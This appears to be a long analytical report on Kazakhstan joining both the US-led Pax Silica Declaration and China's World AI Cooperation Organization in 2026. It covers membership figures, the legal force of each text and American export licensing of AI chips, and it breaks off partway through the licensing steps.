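# Kazakhstan's membership of both the US-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

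## The two initiatives and how Kazakhstan came to join both

On 25 June 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister of artificial intelligence and digital development, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington, bringing Kazakhstan into a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. On 16 July he signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China proposed and hosts, in Shanghai. The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, and no other country appears to have signed both documents. The Declaration is non-binding, while the WAICO agreement is a treaty, which binds a signatory only after the country approves it domestically through ratification.

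Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its Declaration with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank. The name joins the Latin word for peace to silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for computer chips. Its stated purpose is a secure and innovative supply chain for AI. According to the Korea Times (2025), the launch came as the Trump administration sought American dominance in AI and tried to loosen China's control over critical minerals. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. India followed in February and the Philippines in April, according to the Asia Society (2026).

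The idea for WAICO predates Pax Silica, although the organisation itself is newer. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". In practice it focuses on developing countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists its main lines of work as training and joint research, matching technology suppliers with buyers, and support for the United Nations. SESEC traces the plan to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and reads it as an attempt to build alternative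 institutions instead of accepting the existing ones. So neither initiative is neutral, but they differ in scope and membership. Pax Silica concerns who makes and supplies the physical inputs to AI, among partners Washington trusts, while WAICO deals with rules and access and is open to any state.

### From Beijing's proposal to the two signatures

Kazakhstan signed up to Pax Silica first, but it had backed the Chinese plan before Pax Silica existed. On 11 August 2025, within weeks of Li's speech, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told a meeting on AI development in Astana, the capital, that Kazakhstan should support the proposal and take part in the preparations, as Xinhua's *Kazakh president voices support for China's global AI cooperation initiative* (2025) reported. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a move towards Washington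 in June and then "another step, this time toward Beijing" in July. The July signature in Shanghai came almost a year after Tokayev endorsed the plan, so it was not a hasty gesture to placate Beijing after the signature in Washington.

The American side must also have known that a Chinese body was coming. On 17 June 2026, eight days before Madiyev signed in Washington, Chinese officials presented a white paper on global governance, and Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that China was stepping up its work to found WAICO and welcomed all parties to join.

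Madiyev signed the Declaration at the second Pax Silica summit, making Kazakhstan the first Central Asian state in the initiative. He also signed a separate joint statement on AI policy and investment, the AI Opportunity Partnership. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*, Helberg welcomed the country for its critical minerals, its place on the trade corridor across the Caspian Sea and its economic modernisation. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure and High-Tech Manufacturing* (2026) gives Madiyev's reasons for joining as investment, technology transfer, access to partners' markets and a chance to do more than export raw materials.

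In Shanghai he instead stressed that countries now compete for talent, computing power and data, and also for the opportunity to help shape international AI rules. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) quotes him calling participation "of strategic importance". Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

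Tokayev was in China on an official visit, and on 17 July, the day after the signing, he addressed the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Assel G Bitabar describes the staging in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary of 22 October 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Tokayev stood at President Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and sat beside him through the session. He spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and Guterres, and opened in Mandarin. Bitabar notes that hosts settle such arrangements in advance, so the placing is a fair sign that Beijing valued the Kazakh presence, though it is little guide to what Kazakhstan would get in return.

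In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted but not sent a letter warning partners that Pax Silica might be incompatible with rival projects. In November, WAICO's members held their first meeting, in Beijing, where Iran's delegation proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

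On 15 November, at a "Founders Retreat", ten Pax Silica participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The signatories were the seven governments of December 2025 plus Qatar, the Emirates and India. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reported the ceremony, and the American release, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), also proposes five working groups on subjects from supply-chain cooperation to security. Kazakhstan did not sign, but this is weak evidence that its WAICO membership kept it out, because Germany, the Philippines and the European Union did not sign either, and none of them belongs to WAICO.

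### Why AI became a state project

Kazakhstan's interest in both bodies follows from a domestic AI programme that took shape quickly in 2025. In May of that year Tokayev set up a presidential council on AI development, which he chairs. At the August meeting he cited a UN forecast that the world AI market could reach $4.8 trillion by 2033, raising AI's share of the technology industry from 7 to 29 per cent. On 8 September, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Kazakhstan's AI Ambition*, he devoted his annual address to the nation to AI and proposed a ministry for AI and digital development. Ten days later the ministry was in place, headed by a deputy prime minister. An AI law came into force on 18 January 2026. In June the government adopted Digital Qazaqstan, a national strategy running to 2029, and a Digital Code took effect on 12 July, four days before the signing in Shanghai.

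Like many governments, Kazakhstan's sees the leading AI models improving fast and does not want to fall behind. Its more particular motive is to diversify the economy, as successive governments have promised for decades, because oil makes up about half of exports. According to the RUSI commentary, Astana wants AI to make the state and the economy run better and to become an export industry. The Astana Times reports that Astana Hub, the national technology park, already has more than 2,000 companies and that IT exports reached $1.1 billion in 2025, though that is still small compared with oil exports. Kazakhstan does not make the core technology the programme needs, so it has to find foreign suppliers, the most important of which are American and Chinese.

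Long before its AI programme, Kazakhstan had a multi-vector foreign policy, which means that it keeps working relations with all major powers and allies exclusively with none. Geography explains much of this policy. Nargis Kassenova, a specialist on Central Asia, describes the country as both a connector and a buffer between Europe, Russia, the Middle East, South Asia and East Asia. In *Kazakhstan*, Kassenova (2026) calls it a "lightweight" by conventional measures of capability, but one with assets that matter to others.

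Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put this policy under strain. Kukeyeva argues in *From Balancing to Active Hedging* that the war exposed the limits of the older model and pushed Astana into more active hedging, which means cooperating with rival powers at the same time to limit the damage if relations with one of them fail. She traces this practice along six tracks: Russian, Chinese, European, American, Turkic and southern, the last of which includes the Gulf states. In her account, hedging also lets Kazakhstan turn its seats in multilateral forums into economic and political gains. The two AI signatures fit that description closely, since they brought the American and Chinese tracks into the same field of policy within a single month and under the same minister.

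Bitabar argues in the RUSI commentary that Kazakhstan joined both initiatives because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. She thinks most of the world will face the question of what a country without the core technology can build, and what it must trade for the means to build it.

### Is Kazakhstan the only dual member?

The RUSI commentary states that Kazakhstan is so far the only one of 25 Pax Silica signatories that also belongs to WAICO. Press reports in August were more cautious. The Times of Central Asia called Kazakhstan "the only known country" in both, and bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reported only that this "is thought" to be so. The caution was reasonable because published membership figures disagree, and one Kazakh account of the Shanghai signing, if correct, would make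 the claim false.

The best count of Pax Silica signatories is 25. The Asia Society counted 24 at the June summit, including ten new ones that the State Department listed that week (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). Italy became the 25th in July (Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026)). The total includes the European Union as a signatory in its own right, because the Commission signed on its behalf (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)).

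Other published figures count different things. Kazakhstan's AI ministry spoke in June of an alliance of 15 countries but named only 14. The fifteenth appears to have been Taiwan, which is included in Qazinform's Chinese-language report, *哈萨克斯坦成为地区首个正式加入Pax Silica国际倡议的国家*. The ministry's list left out the United States and most of the governments that signed alongside Kazakhstan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, which matches the figure of 25 if Taiwan takes part without being a signatory. Bean also notes that 35 economies signed the AI Opportunity Partnership. That figure is easy to mistake for the membership of Pax Silica because the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) also gives 35 as the number of countries and regions at the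 summit.

WAICO's total has changed mainly because governments kept signing. It had 29 founding signatories on 16 July. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven more states signed the next day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the number to 37. By 9 November it was 38, according to Cao and Sun's Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave that figure when he announced that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* still gave the total as 38 in late November.

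The table lists the members of both initiatives. It includes 24 of the 25 Pax Silica signatories because Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, named only nine of the ten that joined in June in the remarks Qazinform reported. The WAICO column uses the list of 37 published by SESEC.

| Region | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | **Kazakhstan** | **Kazakhstan**, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
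| Rest of Asia, Middle East and Pacific | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Europe, with Russia and Georgia | European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
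| Americas | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama, United States | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Africa | None | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |

Kazakhstan is the only name in both columns. This is still true if the Commission's signature is counted as covering every EU member state, because no EU country is in WAICO.

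Sources conflict on whether Qatar, a Pax Silica member since early 2026, also signed in Shanghai. Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), relaying Kazakhstan's AI ministry, named Qatar and Egypt among the signatories. The Astana Times named them too, though it may well have drawn on the same ministry. Neither country is on SESEC's list. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) independently gives totals of ten African and twelve Asian signatories, with Russia counted separately. SESEC's list of founding members matches those totals exactly, so adding Egypt or Qatar would exceed them. The ministry most likely made a mistake, perhaps by counting delegations that attended the ceremony without signing.

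As of late November 2026, Kazakhstan is the only confirmed member of both initiatives. Guo did not name the thirty-eighth WAICO signatory, which may have signed after the RUSI commentary appeared, so a second dual member cannot be ruled out. But Chinese officials would probably have publicised the signing of a Pax Silica government, since it would have been valuable to Beijing and they have been openly seeking one. In October China invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, and in November its ambassador in Washington invited the United States, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported.

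## What each membership commits Kazakhstan to

Kazakhstan's two memberships rest on the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Partnership, which are statements of intent, and on the WAICO treaty. The two American texts are not binding, but they give more detail about what a signatory should do. The treaty could bind Kazakhstan, but public accounts of it deal mostly with its aims. As of early December 2026, Kazakhstan appears to have only one legal obligation from these memberships, a limited one that comes with signing any treaty. The larger consequences are political and commercial.

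### The Pax Silica Declaration

The Declaration consists of thirteen short paragraphs, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full. In the preamble, signatories recall President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy and predict that growth will flow through every level of the AI supply chain. They then encourage partnerships in eight parts of that chain: software, the most advanced AI models, networks, computing power and chips, advanced manufacturing, transport logistics, minerals processing, and energy. Kazakhstan has most to offer in logistics, minerals and energy, and is mainly a customer for the rest, so it does not closely match the initiative's original idea. According to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), American officials first described Pax Silica as a way to unite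 the countries that are home to the world's most advanced technology companies.

On suppliers, signatories support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors". They also want to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on a supplier that could use it as leverage, and to find partners "committed to fair market practices". On infrastructure, they seek to "build and deploy only trusted information networks", free from the control of countries or entities of concern. These networks include telecommunications systems, fibre-optic cables and data centres. The word "only" makes this stricter than anything else in the Declaration, and outsiders can check it against what a government has bought.

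Even so, the sentence's scope depends largely on what counts as control. It would plainly apply to a data centre in Kazakhstan that a Chinese company owned and ran. It is much less clear whether it would apply to one that a Kazakh company owned and ran with Chinese equipment, or to a network that depended on a Chinese supplier for software updates. The Declaration contains no test for deciding such cases and names nobody to decide them.

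The passages on investment are looser. Governments screen foreign purchases and stakes on security grounds, and can block deals or attach conditions to them. Signatories declare a shared vision of "investment security practices" and intend to cooperate on investment security. They do not list sensitive sectors, set a threshold above which a government must examine a deal, or undertake to notify one another. Kazakhstan can therefore sign without screening any particular Chinese investment. NE Global forecast that the initiative's early work would include coordinated policies on export controls and investment screening.

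Signatories recognise the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" on sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, to prevent "undue access, influence, or control by countries or entities of concern". The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own rules and coordinates how it enforces them. Kazakhstan makes no advanced chips, so for Astana the passage most likely concerns whether the authorities can stop imported technology from being resold to or used by someone the supplier did not approve.

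Signatories also want to protect private investment from state-backed overcapacity and from dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against the non-market practices of third countries. This could mean tariffs or limits on public purchasing, but "as appropriate" leaves the choice to each government. Kazakhstan borders China and trades heavily with it, so it has obvious reasons to decide against such action.

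The Declaration does not name China or define "countries or entities of concern". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, an American law that subsidises chip-making, treats China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as foreign countries of concern, but the Declaration does not refer to that list. This vagueness lets Kazakhstan sign without calling Russia and China, its two largest neighbours, a threat, while the United States can read the phrase as covering both.

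Kazakhstan gets an equally soft commitment in return. Signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology behind the AI economy. This commits them only to try, and the Declaration does not state that signing it makes a country a trusted partner. The United States still decides case by case whether to license exports of advanced chips.

Other signatories have interpreted the Declaration to suit their existing policies. The European Commission presented the EU's signature as a contribution to European technological sovereignty, shortly after adopting a package of measures that included a second Chips Act for Europe's own semiconductor supply. The Declaration evidently allows a wide range of national policies, since the EU could sign an American-led text while trying to rely less on foreign technology. The Kazakh government likewise interpreted it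 to suit its own aims, presenting its signature as a route to investment and technology transfer.

### What "non-binding" means in practice

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, calls the Declaration nonbinding, and the wording supports this. Signatories "encourage", "support", "believe", "seek" and "intend", where a treaty would normally use "shall". The Declaration also lacks the secretariat, court, deadlines and reporting duties that would make a commitment enforceable. It has no withdrawal clause, but it does not need one, because a government could leave by announcing that it no longer supports the text or by no longer attending meetings.

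If Kazakhstan built a network that the United States considered untrusted, it would disappoint the United States but would not break international law. The United States is likewise not legally obliged to provide Kazakhstan with chips, investment or a place in any particular project. The Declaration also has no membership rules, so the United States could stop inviting Kazakhstan without first showing that Kazakhstan had done something wrong.

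Jeffrey Bean, a technology policy specialist at the think tank ORF America, describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the Declaration sits alongside individual agreements between the United States and each partner. Bean sees this as a way for Washington to draw on what each country does best. It also means that binding obligations are likely to come from export licences, loans, grants or contracts with American companies. The Declaration's general wish to protect sensitive technology is unenforceable, but the same requirement written into an export licence has the force of American law. The Declaration still matters because it gives American officials a standard, which Kazakhstan has publicly accepted, to cite when they negotiate such terms.

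Kazakhstan has not signed the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, so its political commitments to Pax Silica are still those in the looser December 2025 text.

### The AI Opportunity Partnership

Madiyev signed the AI Opportunity Partnership during the same summit, but ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, counts it separately from the Declaration. A government can support one without the other, and at least eleven of the Partnership's 35 signatories had not signed the Declaration, which had only 24 at the time. MLex described the Partnership statement as a declaration under the Pax Silica initiative, which is fair given where governments signed it. But the text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, does not mention Pax Silica.

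The statement sets out three areas of cooperation. One is pro-innovation regulation, under which signatories support rules that encourage investment and let companies and citizens "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". Signatories do not promise to repeal existing laws or refrain from passing new ones, so the wording is milder than MLex's summary of it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Kazakhstan can keep its AI law, which has been in force since January. But if Astana later proposed heavy restrictions, American officials and companies could cite the statement in objecting to them.

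Under the heading of broad cooperation, signatories plan joint research and development to expand reliable energy infrastructure, produce critical minerals, train skilled workers and develop trusted semiconductor supply. They will also explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack, including trusted connectivity", to partner countries. The stack is every layer of AI technology, from chips and networks up to models and applications. Few of the 35 economies make the most advanced layers, so a jointly exported stack would probably be largely American, with other countries supplying some parts.

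The remaining area covers private industry. Signatories hope to ease cross-border flows of venture capital, encourage investment in data centres and widen access to computing power. They also want to advance "trusted AI models", expressly including both open-source and closed-source ones. Including open models is useful to Kazakhstan, since a country without a leading AI company can download and adapt them. But the statement has no criteria for deciding which models are trusted, so it is unclear whether a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would qualify.

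The statement differs from the Declaration mainly in having no passage on countries of concern, investment screening or the non-market practices of third countries. Its language on trust and economic security is similar in direction, but it sets out no specific action for signatories to take on China. Madiyev signed both texts in Washington, and the statement is much easier to reconcile with WAICO membership.

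Kazakhstan's AI ministry announced this signature in a separate release, *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*, which does not mention the Declaration. The ministry called the physical foundation of AI a central focus of the statement, and listed minerals, energy, data centres, computing capacity and engineers. This reading is somewhat selective, because regulation and private capital take up more of the statement, but it matches what Kazakhstan wants to sell and acquire. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the statement more modestly, reporting that governments had affirmed a "shared understanding" on innovation and cooperation.

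### PaxPass, the Foundry School and the money behind them

Signing the Declaration does not entitle a country to funding, but the State Department has begun to attach programmes to the initiative. The most developed is PaxPass, a planned system for moving AI-related goods through ports and customs more quickly. It would issue credentials to shipments and record where goods come from and who handles them. Tanner and colleagues report that it would cover semiconductors, other AI infrastructure and critical minerals, and would connect to the tracking systems that customs services, port operators and shippers already use.

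On 1 July 2026 the department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs posted a notice inviting applications for funding. The bureau expected to make three cooperative agreements, a form of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work, each worth between $1 million and $50 million. The money comes from the Pax Fund, which the department created by repurposing an international technology fund under the CHIPS Act. Bean instead gives a figure of $50 billion, requested from Congress. The Brookings figure is more plausible, because $50 billion is a thousand times its upper limit for a single agreement and hard to reconcile with a pilot project in one country.

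The pilot is to take place in Panama, because of the canal. Plans for a second phase are less certain. Tanner and colleagues write that it would follow in other Pax Silica economies if the pilot succeeds. Bean reports that it would focus on India and some Latin American countries but also include states outside Pax Silica, such as Indonesia. If Bean is right, this is somewhat relevant to Kazakhstan, because Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement two weeks after the notice appeared. American officials were apparently willing to include a country that was about to join the Chinese-led body, although they may have changed their minds since. Neither account mentions Kazakhstan as a candidate, though its cargo routes would make it a reasonable one.

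Bean notes that PaxPass's real-time tracking could also help governments enforce export controls on chips and minerals. PaxPass would speed up customs clearance for Kazakhstan, but it would give the United States more detailed knowledge of what crosses Kazakh territory and where it goes. In this way, a vague sentence in the Declaration about protecting technology could become a practical condition of taking part.

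The Foundry School is a training initiative with Stanford University meant to provide curricula for AI workers. Bean lists it among the few tangible results of Pax Silica and wants it extended to developing countries, where demand for technical education is high. He gives no budget or student numbers, so it is hard to judge how far the school has progressed or what it offers Kazakhstan.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. The Philippines has proposed an AI innovation park linked to the Luzon Economic Corridor, an infrastructure project on the country's main island, but Bean writes that partnerships with private companies are not yet final. A proposed Pax Silica investment fund, separate from the State Department's Pax Fund, would combine money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati state investor Mubadala. Bean writes that clear public-private partnerships have yet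 to appear, and he urges Washington to announce investments, agreements to buy minerals or the start of construction by the initiative's first anniversary in December 2026.

Critics have found the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. They have also called its membership inconsistent, because it leaves out Canada and Mexico, two neighbours with which the American economy is closely integrated. The ten signatories of June 2026 add to that impression. They range from the Netherlands, home of the world's leading maker of chip-printing machines, to countries with almost no part in chip production, such as El Salvador. (El Salvador, which Tanner and colleagues list among the ten, is the one that Landau did not name, and it is also outside WAICO.)

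Bean accepts much of this but still considers Pax Silica the best-placed grouping of its kind. He argues that AI depends on physical hardware, cables and satellites, and secure supplies of minerals, electricity and water, and that no country can provide all of these alone. A loose arrangement lets the United States work with each partner on what that partner has. On this view, a mixed membership is to be expected, since a supply chain needs mines and ports as well as chip factories.

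This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, although it does not explain the absence of Canada, which has minerals, energy and AI researchers. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the initiative is unfocused, because a programme covering eight parts of the supply chain still has to choose where to spend money. Bean is asking whether Pax Silica serves American leadership in technology, whereas a Kazakh official would ask what Kazakhstan receives from it. Bean himself warns that the approach will suffer if partners see no clear benefits.

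### The WAICO agreement

WAICO has a more conventional legal basis than Pax Silica. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. "Independent" means it is not part of the United Nations, although Guterres attended the signing. Unlike Pax Silica, an intergovernmental organisation usually has its own legal personality, which allows it to employ staff, hold property and make agreements in its own name.

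WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a body through which communications authorities in the former Soviet states cooperate. Standards can matter commercially because a company whose methods become the common standard finds it easier to sell abroad.

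Kazakhstan's AI ministry posted a draft of the agreement on the government's portal for proposed legal acts. In *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, published by the Kazakh news outlet Orda.kz, Elgeldina reports that members will cooperate on AI governance, standards and safe development "for civilian purposes only". They also aim to narrow the technological gap between countries and exchange good practice.

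The civilian limit seems to apply to the organisation's own work. Nothing in Elgeldina's account suggests that members must give up military AI, and it would be extraordinary for China or Russia to promise that. The limit means WAICO is not a defence arrangement, which helps Kazakhstan's government present it at home and abroad as a development body. It is less reassuring to Washington. American controls on advanced chips exist largely because the same chip can serve a hospital or an army, and calling a joint project civilian does not change that.

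The ministry said it wanted to join as a founder to gain access to an international platform and build AI skills. It expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences. The public could comment until 15 July, and Madiyev signed the next day, so the consultation can have had little influence on a text that 29 governments were about to sign. Kazakhstan did not need to sign so quickly to be a founder, since Chinese officials now also count the states that signed later as founding members.

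Public accounts of the agreement are silent on how the organisation will run. The Chinese ministry, the RCC and Elgeldina describe its aims and areas of work, but none of them sets out:

- which organs WAICO will have and who will lead them
- how members will vote, and whether any of them can block a decision
- who will pay, and whether members owe regular contributions
- what members must do to carry out its decisions
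- how a member can withdraw
- how many states must ratify before the agreement enters into force

The agreement may well contain provisions on all of these, as founding treaties usually do. They would determine what Kazakhstan gains from membership and what it must give in return. For example, Kazakhstan is a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed and hosts. Votes there depend largely on shareholding, and China's share of roughly a quarter lets it block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. A technical body such as WAICO could more easily give each member one vote, but a host that supplied most of the money and staff would still have considerable influence over what the organisation did.

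Kazakhstan's duties as a WAICO member would depend on whether the organization's standards are binding. If WAICO issues them as recommendations, as is common in international standard-setting, Kazakhstan could choose which to adopt. If members had to write them into national law, the commitment would be far heavier and more likely to conflict with American expectations about trusted networks. The ministry's view that joining would have no negative legal consequences suggests the standards would be recommendations, although governments seldom predict problems with treaties they are about to sign.

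Some of what China offers through WAICO is not a treaty obligation. In an opinion article for The Astana Times, *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (2026), Alexander Dergay writes that Beijing plans to provide 5,000 AI training places over five years for participants from developing countries. It is unclear whether these are degrees, scholarships or short courses. China also plans AI cooperation centres with regional groupings, including the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which Kazakhstan belongs. If the 5,000 places were divided evenly among WAICO's 38 signatories, each would receive about 26 a year. That would help Kazakhstan only modestly in building an AI industry, and it has no guaranteed share.

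Dergay also reports that Chinese officials reject what they call the overextension of national security, by which they evidently mean export controls and limits on access to technology. The Declaration takes nearly the opposite approach, with governments coordinating to keep technology from countries of concern. Dergay presents the Chinese position as one of the principles behind WAICO, but there is no indication that the treaty makes it a duty. Kazakhstan has thus associated itself with two incompatible views of what security justifies, with no known legal obligation to act on either.

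### Who has ratified, and what a signature creates

China was the first of the 38 signatories to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision published by Xinhua. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian agency Tatar-inform (*Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*). Acceptance is simpler than parliamentary ratification but normally has the same effect in international law. The instruction to notify China suggests that China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and records who has joined.

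At least two states have approved the agreement, but there is no report that Kazakhstan has. This is only moderate evidence that it has not yet done so, because such a decision can appear in an official legal database without press coverage. However, the government publicised its signature widely and would probably have publicised ratification too.

It is also uncertain whether the treaty is in force for any country. President Xi announced in July that the organisation had come into being. In November, however, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still speaking of preparations and efforts to make WAICO operational, the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible if Xi meant the political launch and Guo meant the remaining legal and administrative work. Signatories can meet in the meantime, as they did in Beijing that month, and prepare decisions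 for later. Kazakhstan had hoped to host the inaugural meeting itself, according to The Astana Times, and has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia.

Kazakhstan and China are both parties to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules on signature. If a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed it has not yet consented to be bound. The state need not carry out the treaty's terms or pay membership dues under it, unless the parties have agreed to apply some of those terms provisionally. But it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party.

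This interim duty is narrow. Kazakhstan would not breach it by criticising WAICO, buying American chips or signing further Pax Silica texts, since none of these would make the treaty pointless. It is hard to think of a realistic Kazakh action that would. To leave at this stage, Kazakhstan would only need to notify the depositary that it did not intend to ratify, as the United States has done with some treaties it had signed.

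Once Kazakhstan had ratified the agreement and it was in force for the country, the government would have to carry it out in good faith and could not cite domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. To leave, it would have to follow the agreement's rules on withdrawal. If there were none, the Vienna Convention would allow withdrawal only if the parties had intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right, and Kazakhstan would have to give at least twelve months' notice.

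Waiting to ratify has some value for a country trying to keep both powers satisfied. As a signatory, Kazakhstan can already attend meetings and call itself a founding member, and it can still leave quickly if American pressure grows. But if it delays for long, states that have ratified may gain the right to vote, choose officials and set the budget before it does. How serious this disadvantage is depends on the provisions about organs and voting.

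### Does either text forbid joining the other?

The Declaration does not mention WAICO, which did not exist when the first governments signed, and contains no promise to stay out of other organisations. Its restrictions concern technology, investment and the networks that a signatory builds. Kazakhstan could therefore satisfy the Declaration in full as an active member of WAICO, or leave WAICO and still fall short because a Chinese company controlled its data centres. The text does not settle whether American officials regard the two memberships as politically compatible.

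The public summaries of the World AI Cooperation Organization's terms do not cover every clause, so they cannot rule out one that excludes members of Pax Silica. But such a clause is very unlikely, because Beijing would probably not have invited the European Commission and the United States to join if Pax Silica membership were a bar.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding political statement | Treaty, binding on Kazakhstan only after ratification and entry into force |
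| Kazakhstan's status | Signed on 25 June 2026; no ratification needed | Signed on 16 July 2026; no report of ratification |
| Duties | Political aims: trusted networks and suppliers, cooperation on investment security, protection of sensitive technology | For now, only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. After ratification, cooperation on civilian AI, with detailed duties not public |
| Money | No dues and no entitlement to funds; the State Department finances separate projects | Rules on contributions not public; China has separately promised training places |
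| Governing body | None; the State Department convenes the partners | Headquarters in Shanghai; organs and voting rules not public |
| Exit | At any time, without a procedure | Before ratification, by notifying the depositary; afterwards, under withdrawal rules that are not public |
| Clause against joining the other | None | None known, and very unlikely |

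## American chips, export licences and data centres

The Pax Silica Declaration gives Kazakhstan no right to buy advanced chips, so Kazakh buyers still depend on export licences from the US Commerce Department. Nearly all of the country's high-end computing power relies on chips exported under these licences. According to the RUSI commentary, both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, a GPU (graphics processing unit), which is the type of chip used to train and run most large AI models. The much larger data centres planned at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city in the north-east, would use newer Nvidia GPUs. American companies also supply the models on which the best-known Kazakh-language AI systems are built, and will soon supply some of the cloud services.

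### How a chip reaches Kazakhstan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts countries into lettered groups. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places Kazakhstan in Group D:1, a national security list that includes most former Soviet republics. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in that group. An order goes through six stages:

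1. The buyer, such as a ministry or a data centre company, orders servers from a manufacturer such as Dell or HPE, which builds them around Nvidia's chips. The buyer states who will own the machines, where they will stand and what they are for.
2. The exporter applies to BIS for a licence, giving the type and number of chips, the buyer and the end user. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. American rules set a target of 90 days for a decision, but difficult cases can take longer.
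3. BIS decides. For Group D:1 it applies a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), which means officials need a reason to refuse. The presumption becomes one of denial if the buyer has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia.
4. BIS attaches conditions to the licence. These commonly limit who may use the chips and forbid the buyer to resell or move them without permission.
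5. The supplier ships the servers. Kazakhstan lets them in free of customs duty and value-added tax.
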